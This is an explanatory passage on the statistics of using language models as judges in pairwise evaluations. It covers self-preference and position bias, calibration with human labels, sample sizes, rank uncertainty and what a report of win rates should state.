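The bias is large enough to change which model ranks first. The eight judges together put Opus first and Terra second, but Terra would put itself first if it were the only judge. In its own rankings, Terra lost an average of only 0.44 comparisons per question, so Opus beat it on at most 44% of the questions. Even if Opus beat all the remaining models on every question, its win rate would be 92%, below Terra's 94%.

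These figures measure disagreement with other judges, not with the truth, because the study's review by doctors is still incomplete. About an eighth of the 1.22 places arises because each of the other judges moves its own answer up, which pushes the rest down. This effect is far too small to explain the differences between judges.

The bias appeared in the main experiment even though the judges did not know which model had written what, and revealing the names reduced it by only 0.09 places. Dropping the scoring criteria left it almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to a familiar style or a familiar kind of evidence. The bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

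Absolute scores can be a misleading measure of self-preference. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.2 places higher. This can happen when a judge scores its own answers harshly but scores other systems' answers even more harshly.

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that isn't in the ranking. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge research proposals by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A second judge from another outside family produced the same order. An outside judge has no answers of its own to favour, but it can still prefer one competitor's style.

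### Position in the prompt

A judge that reads two responses in one prompt may favour whichever comes first. *PRIMEAPE* found this preference, averaged over its judges, for every language and every criterion it tested. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always gave the same verdict again, but both had a position bias above 10 points.

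Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, compared this bias with the gains that researchers report. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 prompts. A system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first than when it came second. The median improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, so the order effect was 1.23 times as large. Only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit reported controlling for order.

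The full 8.6 points would affect a comparison only if one system always came first and its rival always came second. If both systems come first against the baseline, the part of the shift they share cancels. But Anand found that the shift varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. A fixed order moves a win rate half the shift away from the average of the two orders. If the shifts are independent, the error in the gap between two systems therefore has a standard deviation of about 5 points (7.3/2 × √2). With so few prompts, some of the variation is probably chance, so the true figure is likely lower.

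### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, so a judge that picks whichever response is shown first both times gives each response half a win.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out what this leaves behind. Suppose the log-odds of a response winning equal its lead in quality, x, plus b if it comes first or minus b if it comes second. Its average chance of winning is

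m(x) = ½[σ(x + b) + σ(x − b)], where σ is the logistic function

Two equally good responses each get 50%, and the better of two responses always gets more than 50%. If b is the same in every comparison, m rises with the difference in quality and m(−x) = 1 − m(x), so a round robin orders the responses correctly.

Averaging does not restore the size of the gaps. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has b = 2.2. With this judge, a response that would win 73% of the time without position bias wins only 60%. For nearly equal responses, Liu and colleagues show that the effect of a quality difference on the log-odds shrinks by a factor of 1 − D², where D is the judge's rate of picking the first response minus its rate of picking the second. This judge has a D of 0.8, so only 36% of the effect remains.

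This shrinkage can reverse the order of two systems if it affects one more than the other. Suppose A truly wins 70% of its comparisons, but the judge decides half of them purely by position. Averaged over both orders, A wins 50% of that half, so its reported rate is 60%. If B truly wins 65% and position never affects its results, B ranks above A. Ranking systems by judging in both orders therefore relies on position bias being about equally strong for all of them.

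An evaluator can check how much a ranking depends on unstable verdicts. Wang and colleagues judged 1,200 pairs in both orders, and in 250 of them the winner changed or at least one verdict was a tie. They left these unstable pairs out of their main ranking, and counting them as ties gives the same order. Even when they assigned every unstable pair in the least favourable way, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed above GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, although the order within each group could change.

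### Adjusting for length and family

Swapping the order has no effect on a preference for long answers or for the judge's own style. Liu and colleagues instead estimate such preferences together with the systems' strengths. For each comparison, their model sets the log-odds that the first response wins to

γ(s₁ − s₂) + b + cL + dF

Here s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two systems, and γ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality. L is the logarithm of the ratio of the two responses' lengths, divided by its standard deviation. F is 1 if only the first response comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Each judge has its own γ, b, c and d. After fitting the model, the evaluator sets the last three terms to zero and ranks the systems by strength to estimate how they would compare at equal length and without position or family bias.

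On MT-Bench, the version without a position term ranked claude-v1 first of six models. Adding the term put GPT-4 first, which matched a ranking based on 1,689 human votes. The position term also improved predictions on new data far more than the length or family terms did. This doesn't show that length has little effect on the order, because if a system always writes long answers, the resulting wins can be included in its estimated strength, and a model without a length term can still predict well. In the AlpacaEval study, adjusting for length improved agreement with people more than a full round robin did.

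The length adjustment assumes that length affects the judge but not the quality of the answer. If longer answers are better because they cover more, the adjustment removes a real advantage. The adjustment also needs answers of varying length. Suppose A's answers are always twice as long as the baseline's and A wins 62% of the time. Without other data, we can't tell whether A is better or the judge prefers long answers.

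Family bias raises a similar problem. Suppose two families each supply one system and one judge, and both judges split their votes evenly. This could happen because the systems are equal and the judges fair, or because the first system deserved to win 73% of the time but its own family's judge marked it down and the other judge favoured the second system. Liu and colleagues show that no amount of data can distinguish these explanations if all the judges and systems belong to two families. Adding a judge from a third family can distinguish them, provided that judge compares systems across the two families.

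### Calibrating on a small labelled sample

Calibration uses human verdicts on some of the comparisons to correct the judge's win rates on the rest. The most direct method reverses the error formula:

w = (r − α)/(1 − α − β)

The evaluator estimates α from the comparisons that people scored as losses and β from those they scored as wins, and puts both into the formula. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which was published in 1978 as a way to correct disease rates measured with imperfect tests. In the example with A and B, it gives (0.485 − 0.1)/0.7 = 55% for A and (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 50% for B, which puts A ahead of B again.

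Sood proposes a method that also uses how strongly the judge prefers one response:

1. The judge compares all the responses and gives each pair a signed margin z, such as the difference between two scores.
2. A more trusted source, such as a human expert, labels a small sample of the pairs.
3. The evaluator fits a curve m(z) for the chance that the trusted source prefers A when the judge's margin is z.
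4. The average of m(z) over all the comparisons is the estimated win rate.

In Sood's public dataset, where GPT-5 was the trusted source, the fitted curve was 1/(1 + e^(−4.26z)). A margin of 0.1 counts as a 60% chance of winning, and a margin of 0.5 as 89%. Sood proves that the estimate approaches the true win rate as both samples grow, if the labelled sample is separate and the fitted curve converges to the right one for the comparisons in the evaluation. The reanalysis does not test whether the calibrated win rates put systems in the right order.

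Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample as elsewhere, whereas Sood's curve assumes that a given margin is equally good evidence in both places. The second assumption can fail even if the error rates are constant. Suppose the judge misreports 20% of wins and 20% of losses for every system, and the labels come from systems that win half their comparisons. A reported win is then correct 80% of the time, and a reported loss is really a win 20% of the time. If a new system truly wins 20% of its comparisons, the judge reports 32%, and the curve fitted to the labelled systems gives 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 39%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 20%. Lee and colleagues give this argument for choosing Rogan–Gladen.

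### When the labels cover only some systems

Neither method can correct a bias that the labelled sample does not reveal. Applying Rogan–Gladen to the example with different sets of labels gives:

| Labels used | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 55.0% | B |
| Both systems, with separate error rates | 55.0% | 50.0% | A |
| Both systems, pooled in equal numbers | 47.8% | 57.2% | B |
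| A only | 55.0% | 64.3% | B |
| B only | 40.7% | 50.0% | B |

Restoring the order requires separate error rates for each system. Using one α and one β for all systems adjusts every reported rate by the same increasing formula, which can widen the gaps but can't reorder the systems. The same is true of a single curve in Sood's method if the judge reports only wins and losses. With graded margins, a shared curve can change the order, but it can't account for a margin of 0.1 meaning less when it favours a system with long answers. Sood suggests letting the curve depend on features such as topic and length, which helps if the labelled sample is varied enough and the evaluator knows which features matter.

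*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this failure in real data. The judge, Mistral Large, marked individual answers to biology questions as right or wrong. The same error formula applies to this task. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased the false deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

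Fiedler recommends comparing J = 1 − α − β between systems before sharing a calibration, because a large difference shows that sharing is unsafe. Fiedler acknowledges that a small difference does not prove sharing is safe. In the earlier example, J is 0.7 for both A and B, and the order is still wrong. Evaluators therefore need to compare α and β separately. When a new system joins a leaderboard, they also need some labelled comparisons involving it.

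### How much noise calibration adds

Even with labels for every system, calibration can make a ranking worse, because the estimated error rates are themselves uncertain. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by win rate, using human votes from Chatbot Arena as the reference. In each of 100 trials, they used a random 10% of the labelled comparisons for calibration and the rest for testing. The table shows how often each method recovered the full human ranking:

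| Judge | Raw win rates | Calibrated win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% for calibration | 61% | 75% |

Calibration helped the two judges whose raw rankings were usually wrong. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already mostly right, so calibrating it with a small sample added more error than it removed. A larger sample removed more error than it added, but it also left fewer comparisons for testing, which made the raw ranking less reliable.

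Calibration adds uncertainty, as the example with A and B shows. Suppose people label 100 wins and 100 losses for each system and the judge makes unlimited further comparisons. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, the calibrated gap has a standard error of 5.1 points, as large as the gap itself. If people instead labelled 200 random comparisons per system and the evaluator ignored the judge, the standard error would be 5.0 points.

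Lee and colleagues show that if a judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, Rogan–Gladen can beat direct human labelling only when that accuracy exceeds about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the corresponding condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

A method called PPI++ avoids some of this noise. It starts from the human win rate on the labelled sample and adds

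λ × (judge's win rate on the other comparisons − judge's win rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ falls towards zero when the judge is unreliable, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that Rogan–Gladen intervals for real win rates were too wide to be useful. The 90% intervals from PPI++ and two similar methods were much narrower, at about 27 to 30 points, but still too wide to separate most neighbours on a leaderboard. PPI++ also normally needs labels for every system.

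All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers, with a different person judging each order. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Collecting more labels per comparison can reduce the noise from random disagreement. But if the labelers also prefer long answers, calibration will reproduce that preference, and the corrected win rates will follow human choices rather than the base score.

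## How much data is needed, and how to test the conditions

Collecting more comparisons reduces sampling error but not a judge's biases. Before interpreting a gap between win rates, an evaluator needs to know how large the sampling error is and whether the conditions from the earlier sections hold for the ranked systems.

### The sampling error of one win rate

If an evaluator compares two systems once on each of n randomly drawn prompts, with no ties, the observed win rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true win rate. With p at 50% and 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends 4.4 points either way. If 20% of the comparisons end in ties, each counted as half a win, the standard error falls to 2.0 points.

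Telling a win rate of 52% from 50% takes far more than 500 prompts. For a 95% interval of two points either way,

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400

As before, this gives only about an even chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80%, the usual target for statistical power, requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

A leaderboard needs even more data, because it compares many pairs. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equally good, nine or ten pairs would on average look different at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, offers Holm's correction, which tests the most significant pair at 5% divided by the number of pairs. With 190 pairs, that pair's gap must reach about 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96, so detecting a gap of the same size takes about three and a half times as many prompts.

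### Why prompts are the unit

Judging the same prompt again adds less information than judging a new one, because the verdicts on one prompt tend to agree. If each of n prompts gets m judgments, and any two judgments on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the squared standard error is

p(1 − p)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With p at 50% and ρ at 0.6, this gives:

| Design | Judgments | Standard error |
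|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, one judgment each | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 500 prompts, four judgments each | 2,000 | 1.9 points |
| 500 prompts, unlimited judgments | – | 1.7 points |
| 2,000 prompts, one judgment each | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

An evaluator who treated the 2,000 judgments in the second row as independent would report a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 1.9, which is 40% too small. Mistakes of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

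The simplest remedy is to average the judgments on each prompt first and compute the standard error from those averages. Wang and colleagues similarly combined the two presentation orders into one result, since counting them separately would have doubled the apparent sample. Their six pairs of models also shared the same 200 sets of research papers. When they resampled whole sets instead of single pairs, their intervals widened by 11% to 27%.

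Repeated judgments are also worthless if they are stored copies of earlier answers. Anand found that the service relaying calls to the judges had at first returned such copies in 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

The right unit can be larger than a prompt if the claim is broader. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on the knowledge test MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each model's 570,000 answers as separate units, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they used subjects as the units, many rank intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. The first analysis applies only to those questions and wordings, while the second also supports claims about new subjects.

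### Comparing two systems through a baseline

When two systems are compared with the same baseline, the precision of the comparison depends on the share of prompts on which their results differ. If that share is d, the gap δ between their win rates has a standard error of √((d − δ²)/n), where n is the number of prompts. For two equal systems on 500 prompts, this is 3.2 points if their results differ on half of the prompts and 2.4 points if they differ on 30%. The second figure is smaller because the systems tend to win and lose on the same prompts, and an evaluator who ignores the pairing loses this gain in precision.

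The sign-test figures that Don-Yehiya and colleagues give for a 55% majority extend to larger ones. If q is the share of informative prompts on which the better system does better, the number of informative prompts needed at the 5% level with 80% power is roughly

[ (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5) ]²

Dividing by the informative share gives the total:

| Better system ahead on | Informative prompts | Total with the most informative baseline | Total with o3 as baseline |
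|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60% majority with either baseline, but too few to detect a 55% majority. If half of the prompts are informative, a 55% majority among them is a five-point gap in win rate. The one-sided test assumes that the evaluator knew in advance which system should win. Without that knowledge, the number of informative prompts needed to detect a 55% majority rises from 617 to about 780.

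Adding prompts can partly make up for having only one opponent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew random subsets of 50 to 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with Arena's. The round robin's average agreement with Arena hardly changed with the number of prompts. The average for single baselines started lower and nearly matched it at about 600 prompts, but agreement remained much lower with o3 as the baseline.

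### Resampling a whole ranking

Separate intervals for each win rate do not show how secure a rank is. A bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data already collected, can estimate this directly:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement.
2. For each drawn prompt, keep the comparisons of all systems together.
3. Recompute the win rates and rank the systems.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and record how often each system takes each rank.

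The ordinary bootstrap makes the order of nearly tied systems look too certain because it draws as many prompts as the original sample had. Suppose two systems are equally good, but one leads by one standard error by luck. The bootstrap samples centre on that lead, so the leading system comes first in 84% of them, although its true chance of coming first is 50%.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) draw fewer prompts each time so that noise outweighs accidental leads. They prove that the rank frequencies become correct as data accumulates if systems are either exactly equal or separated by a fixed gap. With 500 prompts, they draw 268 by default. In the example, this lowers the lucky system's share only to about 77%, so the correction is incomplete at realistic sample sizes.

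From the rank frequencies, they compute an interval of ranks for each system and form tiers of systems whose intervals all share at least one rank. On AlpacaEval 2, the top tier has three of the 208 models. The size of a tier depends on the confidence level. On the software test SWE-bench Verified, the top tier has 13 of 173 entries with 80% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals.

The same method estimates how much luck inflates the top score. The correction is 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 but 3.9 points on a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks. An evaluator who picks the highest of many win rates should expect it to fall on new prompts.

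Neuhof and Benjamini build rank intervals from paired tests instead. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse. Among ten systems, one significantly worse than two others and significantly better than five could rank anywhere from third to fifth. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes intervals valid for one chosen model from intervals valid for all models at once. A leaderboard needs the second kind, which is wider.

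Resampling prompts leaves the systems' responses and the judge's verdicts fixed. In Anand's data on absolute scores, intervals from resampling prompts alone were 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow because they left out differences between judges.

### Fifty-three published gains

Anand used a calculation that includes the judges to assess the 53 published win-rate gains mentioned earlier, which had a median of 7.0 points. These gains were among 157 usable improvements in 227 papers that compared systems with a model as judge.

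To find the smallest gain that such an evaluation could reliably detect, Anand split the variation in win rates into parts. In simplified notation, with n prompts, k judges and one run, the floor is

1.96 × √(2V), where V = P/n + J/k + R/(nk)

P measures how much the systems' relative results vary from prompt to prompt, J measures how much they vary from judge to judge, and R is the remaining variation. Adding prompts shrinks the first and third terms but not J/k. In Anand's pairwise experiment, J was 0.0011, so with one judge the floor is 9.2 points (1.96 × √0.0022) even with unlimited prompts. With 500 prompts, the floor is 10.1 points for one judge and 7.5 for two. Of the 53 gains, 37 were below the one-judge floor and 27 were below the two-judge floor.

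The floor applies to the claim that one system would beat another under judges in general, so these counts do not mean that 37 of the gains were false. If a paper claims only that one named judge prefers its system, J drops out and the floor at 500 prompts is about 4 points, well below the median gain.

The value of J is also uncertain because it comes from only 11 systems and four judges. Anand's other fits, which use one presentation order or leave out the oldest models, put J between 0.00034 and 0.00207. With unlimited prompts and one judge, that range gives floors from 5.1 to 12.6 points. Anand also acknowledges that the floor comes from a different baseline, prompts and judges than the published claims. The survey is good evidence that many gains are too small for their data to support, but the figure of 37 is approximate.

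### A matrix to test

The research proposals that Wang and colleagues compared can show how to test the conditions. Each pair of models met on 200 sets of papers. Counting unstable verdicts as ties with half credit gives these win rates, in percent:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | – | 63 | 86.75 | 94 | 81.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | – | 81.25 | 88.75 | 69 |
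| GLM-5 | 13.25 | 18.75 | – | 61.75 | 31.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 11.25 | 38.25 | – | 18.5 |

To show what failure looks like, suppose that GPT-5.2 had beaten DeepSeek-V3.2 only 55% of the time instead of 94%. Every head-to-head winner stays the same, but the order by win rate changes in two places:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real win rate | 81.25 | 69 | 31.25 | 18.5 |
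| Altered win rate | 68.25 | 69 | 31.25 | 31.5 |

### Comparing the rows

The first test checks strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that a better system does at least as well as a worse one against every third opponent. The test orders the systems by their head-to-head majorities, because no other order can meet the condition if every pair has a clear winner. It then compares each row of the win-rate table with the row below it, column by column.

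In the real matrix, GPT-5.2 does better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 against GLM-5 (86.75% to 81.25%) and against DeepSeek-V3.2 (94% to 88.75%). The other two pairs of neighbouring rows also pass. In the altered matrix, GPT-5.2 wins 55% against DeepSeek-V3.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, one row lower, wins 88.75%. GLM-5 also does worse than DeepSeek-V3.2 against GPT-5.2 (13.25% to 45%).

Passing the test on the observed figures does not prove that the conditions hold. The lead of 86.75% to 81.25% has a standard error of about 2.9 points if we treat the two rates as independent, so its 95% interval just includes zero. A small violation would not matter in this case, because even if Claude Sonnet 4.6 had won every comparison with the two lower models, its win rate would be 79%, still below GPT-5.2's 81.25%.

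### Testing against the best monotone curve

With twenty systems, the row test involves 342 comparisons with third opponents, and some will fail by chance even if the condition holds. Chawla and colleagues provide a test for the whole matrix, adapted from work by Singh and Davidov. It asks whether the violations are larger than random error around a single ordering would produce:

1. Sort the systems by win rate.
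2. For every three systems i, j and k in that order, record how far i's win rate against k falls below the larger of i's rate against j and j's rate against k. Record zero if it does not fall below. Average these shortfalls.
3. Fit the curve that best predicts each pair's result from the gap between the two overall win rates. The curve may take any shape that never falls as the gap grows, and it must give 50% when the gap is zero.
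4. Simulate 1,000 sets of results from the curve, with the real number of comparisons per pair, and compute the average shortfall in each.
5. Find the share of simulations with a shortfall at least as large as the real one. A small share is evidence against a single ordering.

The real matrix has no shortfall in any of its four triples, so it passes without simulation. Its results also fit a rising curve almost perfectly. The only exception is that a pair with a gap of 12.75 points has a head-to-head rate of 61.75%, lower than the 63% for a pair with a gap of 12.25 points. The fitted curve gives both pairs 62.4%.

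The altered matrix has an average shortfall of 3.25 points, but the clearest sign of trouble is the poor fit for one pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 now ranks above GPT-5.2, so its fitted win rate against GPT-5.2 must be at least 50%. It won 37% of 200 comparisons, about 3.7 standard errors below 50%. In a large matrix, the average can hide a serious failure, so an evaluator should also look at the worst-fitting pairs.

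Chawla and colleagues rejected the single ordering for nearly all their combinations of model and task, and violations remained when they fixed the wording and the presentation order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations varied greatly in size. With wording and order fixed, the median excess over the simulations was 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With enough comparisons, even a harmless violation becomes statistically significant.

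The test has two weaknesses when the competitors are systems. It uses gaps in win rate in place of gaps in score, which Chawla and colleagues justify only for scores fairly close together. The simulation also draws each pair's results independently, although in most evaluations all pairs share the same prompts.

### Changing the baseline, the pool and the tie rule

An evaluator with the full matrix can recompute the ranking under other choices at no extra cost. Each column shows what a different baseline would have produced. In the real matrix all four baselines give the same order, but the altered matrix gives three different ones:

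| Baseline | Order in the altered matrix |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| GLM-5 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 |

Extreme baselines compress the gaps between other systems, so some swaps between closely ranked systems will be noise. A swap is a real failure if it appears in most bootstrap samples.

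The next test is to remove one system at a time and check whether the order of the others changes. In the real matrix, it never does. In the altered matrix, removing DeepSeek-V3.2 moves GPT-5.2 from just behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 to well ahead of it, by 75% to 59%. When the order of two systems depends on a third, the evaluator should also report the direct comparison between the two.

For the tie rule, add up each system's wins and losses:

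| | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 424 | 49 | 127 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 347 | 119 | 134 |
| GLM-5 | 118 | 343 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61 | 439 | 100 |

Each system has more wins and fewer losses than the one below it, so the order holds under every common tie rule. It could fail only if one system had both more wins and more losses than another.

Counting every tie as a win for the lower-ranked model reverses two of the head-to-head results but doesn't change the order of the models by overall win rate. GPT-5.2 then leads by only 70.7% to 69.8%.

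Changing the judge costs more but can reveal errors that none of these recalculations would. GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 shrank from 12.25 points to 4.5 when Wang and colleagues used a second judge.

### Checks that need scores or extra runs

None of the tests on the matrix can show whether the order matches the base scores, because a judge who always prefers longer answers could pass them all. To check this, the evaluator needs some absolute scores from a source more trustworthy than the judge.

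If every response has a score, a plot of the paired score differences shows whether their mean and median fall on opposite sides of zero. If they do, the win rate and the mean score give opposite orders. Another useful check is to remove the few largest differences and recompute the mean. If the mean changes sign, the order by mean score depends on those few prompts, and someone should read the responses to them.

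If scoring every response is impractical, evaluators can score a random subsample and compare the order of the systems' mean scores with their order by win rate. Suppose the paired differences between two systems have a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale. With 200 prompts, the mean difference has a standard error of 0.14, so a reversal of 0.3 points or more is evidence of a real conflict, while a smaller one could be chance. Small subsamples can also miss rare failures. If a system fails badly on 5% of prompts, a subsample of 60 prompts has about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

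A language model is a poor source for these scores unless it has a good rubric. When one judge scored each response from 0 to 5 on 30 prompts, Anand found that the smallest detectable difference between systems was 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. On MT-Bench, the share of variation due to the systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4% when the judge used the benchmark's own instructions, a ten-point scale, and reference answers for some questions. Disagreement between a win-rate order and a subsample scored by a language model may therefore come from the scores.

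A final check is to enter the same system twice under different names, with newly generated responses. The two copies should differ significantly in about 5% of trials, and a much higher rate means the evaluator has underestimated the error. Anand ran this check on absolute scores and found false differences in 2.5% of cases. Levtsov and Ustalov ran a similar test on three simulated classifiers that answered 1,000 questions at random. All three had an accuracy of about 50%, but the Bradley–Terry ranking consistently favoured one of them.

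### What a report of win rates should state

Most published evaluations leave out something that a reader would need to repeat these tests. In Anand's audit, 91% of papers named the judge and 70% gave the number of prompts, but only 46% reported any uncertainty, 39% gave the judge's exact version and 20% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation. A reader can repeat the tests if the report includes:

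- the wins, losses and ties for every pair of systems, with the tie rule behind the headline figure
- the number of prompts, where they came from, and how many judgments each one received
- the result of every comparison, labelled by prompt, so that readers can resample prompts and keep the systems together
- the baseline and its informative share, or the schedule that decided which systems met
- every system in the pool, including any that the evaluator removed, and the weight of each task or group of voters
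- the judge's exact version and instructions, the treatment of presentation order, and whether repeated calls could return stored answers
- the method behind each interval, the unit it resamples, and whether it covers one system or the whole ranking
- any absolute scores or human labels, with the rule for choosing which responses received them
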